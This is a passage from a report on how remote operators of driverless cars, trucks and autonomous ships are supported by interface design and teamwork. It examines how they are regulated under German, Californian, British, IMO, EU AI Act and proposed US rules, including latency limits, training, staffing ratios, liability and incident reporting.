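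In another experiment that Saghafian and colleagues review, in which a single operator managed two vessels, experienced operators found the work less demanding than beginners did but took longer, apparently because they were more careful. A centre that judged its staff mainly by response time would rate these operators below less careful beginners.

Operators also need to practise as a team. Lynch developed behavioural markers, which are observable actions that an assessor can use to judge how well a team works. Her nine categories include leadership, adaptability, trust, monitoring one another's performance and closed-loop communication, in which the receiver repeats a message and the sender confirms that it is correct. If the Watchkeeper crew had done this when somebody said "engine cut", they would at least have discovered who had spoken, although they had so little time left that they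 might not have finished the exchange.

Splitting a job between several people can reduce each person's workload. In the *Estelle* exercise one operator did everything, whereas Thieme and colleagues' plan would have a second person deal with the passengers and the rescue services. For cars, *Introducing ROADS* describes a proposed structure in which a coordinator keeps track of all incidents, some operators control individual vehicles and others manage the fleet.

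Extra people also have to keep one another informed, which takes time, and they can make it unclear who is in command, as in the crowded Watchkeeper control station. If two operators each assume that the other has called the fire service, the call may not get made, whereas an operator working alone would know that nobody else will make it. The procedure should name one person for each task, and the team should rehearse what to do when that person is busy.

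### More information or fewer decisions

Designers can help struggling operators by showing them more information or by giving them less to do. *Introducing ROADS* provides some of the best evidence for the second approach. Its 23 participants guided simulated cars through motorway roadworks by drawing a path with the mouse, placing a series of points for the car to follow, or choosing from several paths that the software offered. They had two minutes to deal with one to four cars.

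Without zooming, a participant needed at least ten inputs per car to draw the path, seven to place points and three to choose among the offered paths. Participants resolved the fewest requests when drawing. They preferred choosing and rated it the most usable, although they were less satisfied with it. Choosing may have felt less satisfying because it left them less to do, which would fit the passivity that Madsen observed on ships.

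The experiment had no latency, and people's preferences don't show whether they would notice a bad path among the options. If the software has not detected a worker in the road, all the paths it offers might go through the spot where the worker is. A person has to look at the road to draw a path, but can choose one just by picking the shortest line.

Operators who make fewer decisions also get less practice, as Porathe warns, and Ocean Autonomy's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance* adds that the remaining interventions are likely to be more complex and urgent. Simulator sessions can replace some of the lost practice. The need for practice is a poor reason to keep tedious decisions in the operator's daily work, where a tired person might get them wrong.

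The evidence on whether more information helps operators is mixed. The full engine-room display helped when the work was hard, and decision-support software improved performance in Veitch and colleagues' vessel simulator. Zhang and colleagues describe a single operator in a bridge simulator who chose a more cautious manoeuvre, slowing down before turning sharply, after the researchers added a camera view to the radar data. But viewers in Mutzenich's study understood a drive less well with a rear-view picture, and too much explanation made some navigators in Madsen's study passive.

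These results conflict less than they seem to, because a design can show operators more information and still require fewer decisions. The sparse engine-room display showed less, but engineers had to decide repeatedly which box to open. The offered paths in the roadworks study gave operators more to look at but spared them most of the drawing. In both cases, people did better with the design that required fewer actions. Extra information seems to help when it is already in view and relevant to the decision at hand, and to hurt when operators have to search for it, combine it or read through it.

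Designers should therefore first relieve the supervisor of decisions that the vehicle can safely make or avoid, and then show the supervisor the evidence needed for those that remain. On the Florø ferry, nobody should have to decide whether to drop the anchor after a total power failure, because the ferry can do it automatically. The supervisor may still have to decide whether to tow a burning ferry or take the passengers off first, and needs to know where the fire is, how bad it is and whether anyone is hurt.

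## What the law asks of remote operators and their employers

Companies can voluntarily adopt good alarm rules and sensible operating limits, but these cost money, and a company that skips them can undercut its competitors. Legislators have therefore begun to set minimum requirements for remote operation. Most of these rules are recent, and some are not yet in force.

| Rules | Status in October 2026 | Who is in charge |
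|---|---|---|
| International code for autonomous ships | Voluntary since 1 July 2026; binding version expected in 2032 | The master, who may be ashore |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passenger permits in force since 15 May 2026; operator licensing not yet in force | A licensed operator, normally a company |
| German law on autonomous driving | In force since 2021 | A technical supervisor |
| German remote-driving ordinance | In force from 1 December 2025 to 30 November 2030 | The remote driver |
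| California's rules on autonomous vehicles | Adopted on 28 April 2026; some parts started later | The manufacturer and its remote staff |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Due to apply from December 2027 or August 2028; hardly reaches vehicles directly | People assigned to oversee the system |
| US federal bills | Proposals | Depends on the bill |

### Who must be able to step in

Germany passed its law on autonomous driving in 2021 and a detailed ordinance in 2022. The law requires every driverless vehicle to have a technical supervisor, who must be an individual rather than a company. The supervisor can switch off the automation and approve manoeuvres from a distance, but does not have to watch the vehicle continuously.

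When the vehicle cannot continue normally, it proposes a manoeuvre. The supervisor must approve it if the vehicle's data are sufficient to assess the situation and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. A supervisor who can't tell what is in front of the car therefore has a legal reason to keep it waiting. The vehicle must also not carry out any instruction that would endanger people, and must enter a minimal risk condition instead. Of the rules for remote assistance, these come closest to ensuring that the supervisor can understand the situation, because the duty to approve depends on having enough information.

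California's new rules, set out in the Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order to Adopt*, focus on the power to stop the car. Remote assistants and remote drivers must be able to bring a car to a controlled stop in its path and keep it there. They must also be able to immobilise it or have it move as emergency officials direct. These powers are useful only if the operator knows when to use them, which the rules cover in much less detail.

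The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its code for autonomous ships in May 2026. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* says that the master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even when not on board. But if anyone is aboard, the master should be there too, according to The Nautical Institute's *Maritime Safety at the IMO*.

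That settles who is in charge. IMO's earlier review had identified this as one of the main problems, along with remote operators' responsibilities and liability, according to the shipping news site gCaptain. But a master ashore can still miss that a hull is rolling heavily. Until a flag state, the country where the ship is registered, adds its own requirements, the code ensures that someone is formally in charge but does not ensure that they understand what the ship is doing. It also applies only to cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026), so small passenger ferries like the *Estelle* depend on national rules.

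Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets ministers license "no-user-in-charge operators", which will oversee journeys in which nobody in the vehicle is responsible for driving. A licensed operator will have general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. It seems sensible to put this duty on the organisation that hires the staff and buys the screens. However, the Act does not describe what the person at the screen must see or know, so ministers have to settle that in regulations. The government collected views on operator licensing for the Department for Transport's *Developing the automated vehicles regulatory framework*, and plans to have the whole system running in the second half of 2027.

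Companies can already apply to run passenger services under a separate part of the Act, which took effect in May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force*. Britain has a legal term for the company in charge but does not yet have a general standard for the people who do the work.

### How fast, and with what information

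Germany's rules for remote driving are the most exact. The Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), an ordinance from the federal transport ministry, limits latency to 0.2 seconds, counting both the video's journey to the operator and the command's journey back. If the delay rises above that, the driver must slow down so that the car travels no further during the delay than it would have done at 0.2 seconds:

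adjusted speed = current speed × 0.2 ÷ current delay in seconds

At 50 km/h, a car covers 2.8 metres during a 0.2-second delay. If the delay grows to 0.25 seconds, the driver has to slow the car to 40 km/h so that it still covers 2.8 metres in that time. By the same formula, the limit would be 20 km/h for a delay of half a second. The driver's screen must show the current delay, the car's projected path and its total stopping distance, which includes the driver's own reaction time.

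The stopping distance is probably the most useful of these. At 50 km/h, a driver who takes one second to react covers about 14 metres before braking, five times what the permitted latency adds. The formula accounts for poor connections but not for slow recognition, and a driver can misjudge a gap on a flat screen even with no delay.

California requires a company to state its average and maximum latency in its safety case, the structured argument that its service is safe enough, and to describe how it tested that the service copes with these delays. The state does not set a maximum latency. The company must also describe what data its remote assistants receive and how the data support their awareness of the situation. A regulator can question a weak answer, but the rules set no minimum standard for the data or the awareness.

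Since 1 July 2026, California has required autonomous vehicle companies to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must have "situational awareness" of the vehicle. During an earlier blackout in San Francisco, dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

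The rules do not define that term, so a company could probably claim to comply by showing the operator a vehicle's location on a map. If a fire captain calls about a car blocking a hydrant, an operator with only that map could answer at once without knowing that a hydrant is there. Experts expected remote truck drivers to need one to three minutes to understand a scene, so a company that takes the requirement seriously would have to give the operator live video and a record of recent events before the operator speaks to the captain.

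The 30-second limit also covers only calls from emergency officials. When a car requests help with a school bus or a dark traffic light, California requires the company to describe its response times but does not cap them. Leaving them uncapped is partly wise, because a deadline could have pressed the agent in Austin to answer even sooner. A safer rule would limit how long a request may wait for an operator, but not how long the operator may take to answer.

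German law requires the vehicle to alert the technical supervisor with enough time in reserve, but it too sets no number of seconds, so the manufacturer has to work out how much time is enough. The manufacturer could take account of the findings on takeover times, provided that the authority approving the vehicle asks for the calculation.

### Qualifications and training

The same legal systems differ considerably in what operators must know. Germany's 2022 ordinance called for technical supervisors with an engineering degree or a technician's qualification in a field such as vehicle or electrical engineering. People with this training should understand how the automation can fail, which helps to meet the tracing condition. But an engineering degree doesn't show that somebody can recognise a school bus's signals in poor light, and requiring one makes supervisors expensive.

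Remote drivers in Germany must be at least 21, have held a European licence for three years without a break, and work for the vehicle's keeper, the person or company that runs it. They do not need a degree. Their training must cover latency and how to compensate for it, faults in the video, motion sickness caused by screens, workload and situation awareness. The keeper must then check each driver's performance regularly, on real trips or in a simulator. These requirements and the limit on latency give a remote driver a reasonable chance of understanding the road, at least in the approved area.

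California sets stricter requirements for remote drivers than for remote assistants. A remote driver needs a state permit, three years with a valid licence and a nearly clean record, and the company must assess the risk of fatigue. A remote assistant needs only a valid licence and the company's training. The company must certify assistants for each type of request, so it may not give a question about a school bus to someone certified only to check cabins.

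Remote assistants can do more than advise. In Austin, an assistant's one-word answer sent a car past a bus that was loading children, which is at least as serious as steering into a fence at 8 mph. This weakens the case for a lighter standard for assistants, which makes sense if they only advise. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV aligned its definitions of the two jobs with SAE International's after companies complained that the draft did not match industry practice. SAE's distinction is based on who performs the driving task and was not meant to measure how much harm a mistake could do.

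The rules on working hours have the same gap. According to the Assembly's paper, remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour window, while remote drivers of cars have no such limit. The rules for remote assistants set no limit either, so a 12-hour shift like those of Aurora's remote staff would be legal. A certificate for each type of request is a good start, but California's rules do more to ensure that remote operators are trained than that they are alert.

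Ships have the loosest requirement. The main international convention on seafarers' training (STCW) was written for people aboard. Infomarine's *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first ever MASS Code* reports that flag states "may" consider STCW standards for roles in a remote operation centre, so one state could require an experienced navigator while another accepts a short course. According to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026), IMO expects to set up a working group in December 2026 to plan an experience-gathering phase for the code, and work on the binding version is due to continue in 2028. If most early operators have worked on a ship's bridge, they may manage without a training standard, but later operators without that experience will need one.

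### How many vehicles

A remote driver in Germany may drive only one vehicle at a time. German law sets no limit on how many vehicles a technical supervisor may oversee, and California sets none for remote assistants. A Californian company does, however, have to explain how it assigns requests and decides how many people must be available, so the DMV can question that explanation after a blackout.

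The basic American rule for small commercial drones allows a pilot to operate only one aircraft at a time. A company that wants a pilot to operate more can apply to the Federal Aviation Administration for a waiver, but it has to show that its automation and staff can handle them safely. California gives driverless car companies more freedom at the start, and the regulator may learn that a remote operator has too many cars only when the cars begin to queue.

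### Who answers for harm

In Germany, compensation for someone injured by a vehicle usually comes from the vehicle's keeper, who is liable for harm from its operation even without being at fault, and from the keeper's insurance. A person who steers remotely is legally the driver for as long as they are controlling the vehicle or ought to be. The law presumes a driver was at fault unless the driver shows otherwise. A technical supervisor is not a driver, so a claimant would have to prove that the supervisor made a culpable mistake.

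One employee could therefore face different legal tests for two mistakes in the same shift, depending on whether they were approving a path or driving the vehicle remotely. The keeper's insurance has to cover both jobs, which protects employees who have little money. For remote driving, the keeper must also store operating data and give them to injured people who need them for a claim. The data could show, for instance, whether the driver braked late or the command arrived late, which matters to the driver because the law presumes they are at fault.

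Under a 2018 law, the insurer of a self-driving vehicle in Britain pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever caused the accident. The 2024 Act will add criminal offences for withholding safety information or giving false information, with heavier penalties if a death or serious injury follows. These offences fit a case like Cruise's, in which officials accused the company of concealing part of a crash, but they would not by themselves determine whether a remote operator who gave a wrong answer was careless or badly equipped.

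California leaves compensation mostly to ordinary law on negligence and defective products, and requires companies to show that they can pay up to $5 million in claims. An employer is normally liable for its employees' negligence, but liability is less clear when the operators work for a contractor. Police can now issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. According to the Assembly's paper, the notice carries no set penalty, unlike a ticket for a human driver.

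In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, Philip Koopman says that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company, and that counting violations might be enough if the count leads to consequences. The DMV has more serious measures than fines. It can now cut a company's fleet, area or operating hours, whereas before it could only suspend or revoke the permit. If it uses these powers when a company accumulates notices, managers will have a stronger reason to find out why their operators are giving wrong answers.

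A ship's master has overall responsibility for safety, but injured parties generally claim against the shipowner. International conventions often let the owner limit the total it pays. This split between responsibility for safety and liability for damage is common in transport, and it does no harm as long as the master has the information and authority to act.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act gives the fullest legal description of a person who can oversee a machine. It requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The measures needed depend on the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The table applies the article's main requirements to remote operation, using examples that are not in the Act.

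| What the overseer must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice faults | Knows that answering "No" will send the car past the bus |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Checks a proposed path before approving it |
| Interpret the output correctly | Can tell a firm detection from a guess |
| Disregard or override the output | Can reject a manoeuvre without having to offer another |
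| Interrupt the system so that it halts safely | Can stop a vehicle somewhere other than a railway crossing |

Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If these duties applied in full to remote assistance, a company would struggle to defend a screen that showed an operator a question about a school bus without explaining how the answer would affect the car's behaviour.

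But the Act leaves most transport to other laws. Article 14 does not apply directly to motor vehicles, marine equipment, mainline trains or civil aircraft, including many drones. When EU officials write new technical rules for those products, they must take the Act's requirements into account. A car maker must therefore follow the vehicle rules, and Article 14 matters only as far as those rules adopt it.

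The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles already mention a "remote intervention operator", who may help the vehicle from outside but may not drive it. This sets the limits of the job but does much less than Article 14 would to ensure the operator's understanding.

Coverage is patchier for other vehicles. The list covers equipment on ships but not ships as a whole. The EU's railway directive excludes metros, so driverless metros seem to fall outside both that list and the Act's list of high-risk uses, although they depend on control rooms more than mainline trains do. National safety authorities still regulate metros.

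Article 14 may also apply to remote operation centres because the Act treats some software for managing workers as high-risk, including systems that monitor and evaluate their performance. If a centre used AI to rank its operators by speed and accuracy, a person would have to oversee the ranking properly. The law could then protect operators from a misleading score more directly than it would protect the public from a misleading question on the operators' screens. AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic is also high-risk, but it is unclear whether that includes a company's software for dispatching its own cars.

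The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. The duties for listed uses, such as managing workers, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. For vehicles, the dates matter less than whether EU officials write requirements like those in Article 14 into the technical rules for each kind of vehicle.

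### The dispute over ratios, foreign staff and disclosure

No American federal law sets standards for the people who assist driverless cars, and the bills before Congress would set only some. The BUILD America 250 Act would require remote drivers, remote assistants and dispatchers for driverless trucks to be "physically located within the United States" or its territories, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026). The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey has promised a broader bill covering location, latency, qualifications and reporting.

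Companies can reasonably object to a law that fixes the number of vehicles per operator. Operators get many easy requests from a car that relies on them for cabin checks, but only a few hard ones from a car that contacts them just in emergencies. Demand also changes with the weather, the hour and every software update, so a limit set this year could be far too strict or too lax by the next. A cap at Waymo's ordinary ratio would not have prevented the blackout backlog, which was caused by the timing of the requests.

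Critics can reply that a company left to choose its own ratio will staff for a normal day. An inspector can also easily check a ratio by counting operators and cars. A limit on waiting times would address delays more directly, but a company could meet it every day for a year and still fail in an earthquake. The approach for drones suggests a compromise in which regulators set a cautious default ratio and let a company exceed it after showing in a drill that its operators can handle a citywide surge.

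**Foreign staff.** Waymo defends its centres in the Philippines by pointing to the operators' training and limited powers. The time difference may also reduce night shifts. California accepts the arrangement in principle, as the DMV has told the Assembly that it considers a foreign licence valid. A rule requiring operators to work in the US would not have prevented the wrong answer in Austin, because it came from Michigan.

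Markey stresses security, warning in a letter to the companies that hostile actors could physically take over a foreign centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles" (quoted in MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators*, 2026). That is more control than Waymo says its overseas staff have, but intruders could still block a city's streets without driving the cars if they could send false answers to thousands of them.

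The critics have a stronger argument about enforcement. American investigators can more easily inspect a desk, seize records or interview an operator in Michigan than in Manila. Germany requires remote drivers and their equipment to be in the country, which keeps them within its authorities' reach. But a location rule does not ensure that operators understand the scene. That depends on the screen, the training and the time available, which the clause in the truck bill does not address.

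Companies told Markey that disclosing figures on remote assistance would reveal trade secrets, or would mislead the public because firms count requests differently. German hauliers object more generally to paperwork. An entry in the Bundestag lobby register calls the requirements in the draft remote-driving ordinance excessive and warns that they could keep the technology out of everyday haulage. The final ordinance requires each keeper to commission independent research into how remote driving affects traffic and the drivers, with a final report after three years. The research must also examine whether the ordinance's requirements are useful, which will give hauliers a chance to show that some are not.

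California's DMV no longer collects disengagement reports, which it considered a poor guide to safety because they included precautionary and routine interventions. Companies must instead report each "vehicle immobilization", a stop in a traffic lane that ends only when someone retrieves the car or drives it, in person or remotely. The reports should help identify cars that block ambulances or stop on railway tracks.

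A stop that ends when a remote assistant answers a question does not have to be reported. After a blackout like San Francisco's, Waymo might have to report only the stoppages that needed retrieval, about 63 of 1,593. The regulator would see the worst cases but miss most of the queue of requests that caused them, unless it asked for that information separately.

Congress is considering its own reporting rules. Senator Markey's AV Safety Data Act would require figures on miles travelled, unplanned stoppages and injuries (Senator Markey's office, 2026). A rival bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, would create a national collection of crash and mileage data that includes trucks (Gallagher, *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking*). A House panel advanced the SELF DRIVE Act by 12 votes to 11 in February, and the bill would override state restrictions (Briceno, 2026, *Congress moves to set national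 rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*).

Supporters of a federal law argue that companies need one national standard instead of many state ones. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told the House that some of the proposals were gifts to industry that would remove state and local protections. This objection has some merit for remote operation, because California has rules for remote staff and the federal government has none. A federal law that overrode California's rules without replacing them would leave remote operation less regulated.

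Crash and mileage totals alone would not show how often remote operators answer safety-critical questions wrongly. Companies could report that error rate to regulators in confidence, using a common definition of a safety-critical question, which would address most objections about trade secrets and inconsistent counting. They would first have to check their operators' answers against what was actually on the road. Regulators could reasonably require that check even if the results were never made public.
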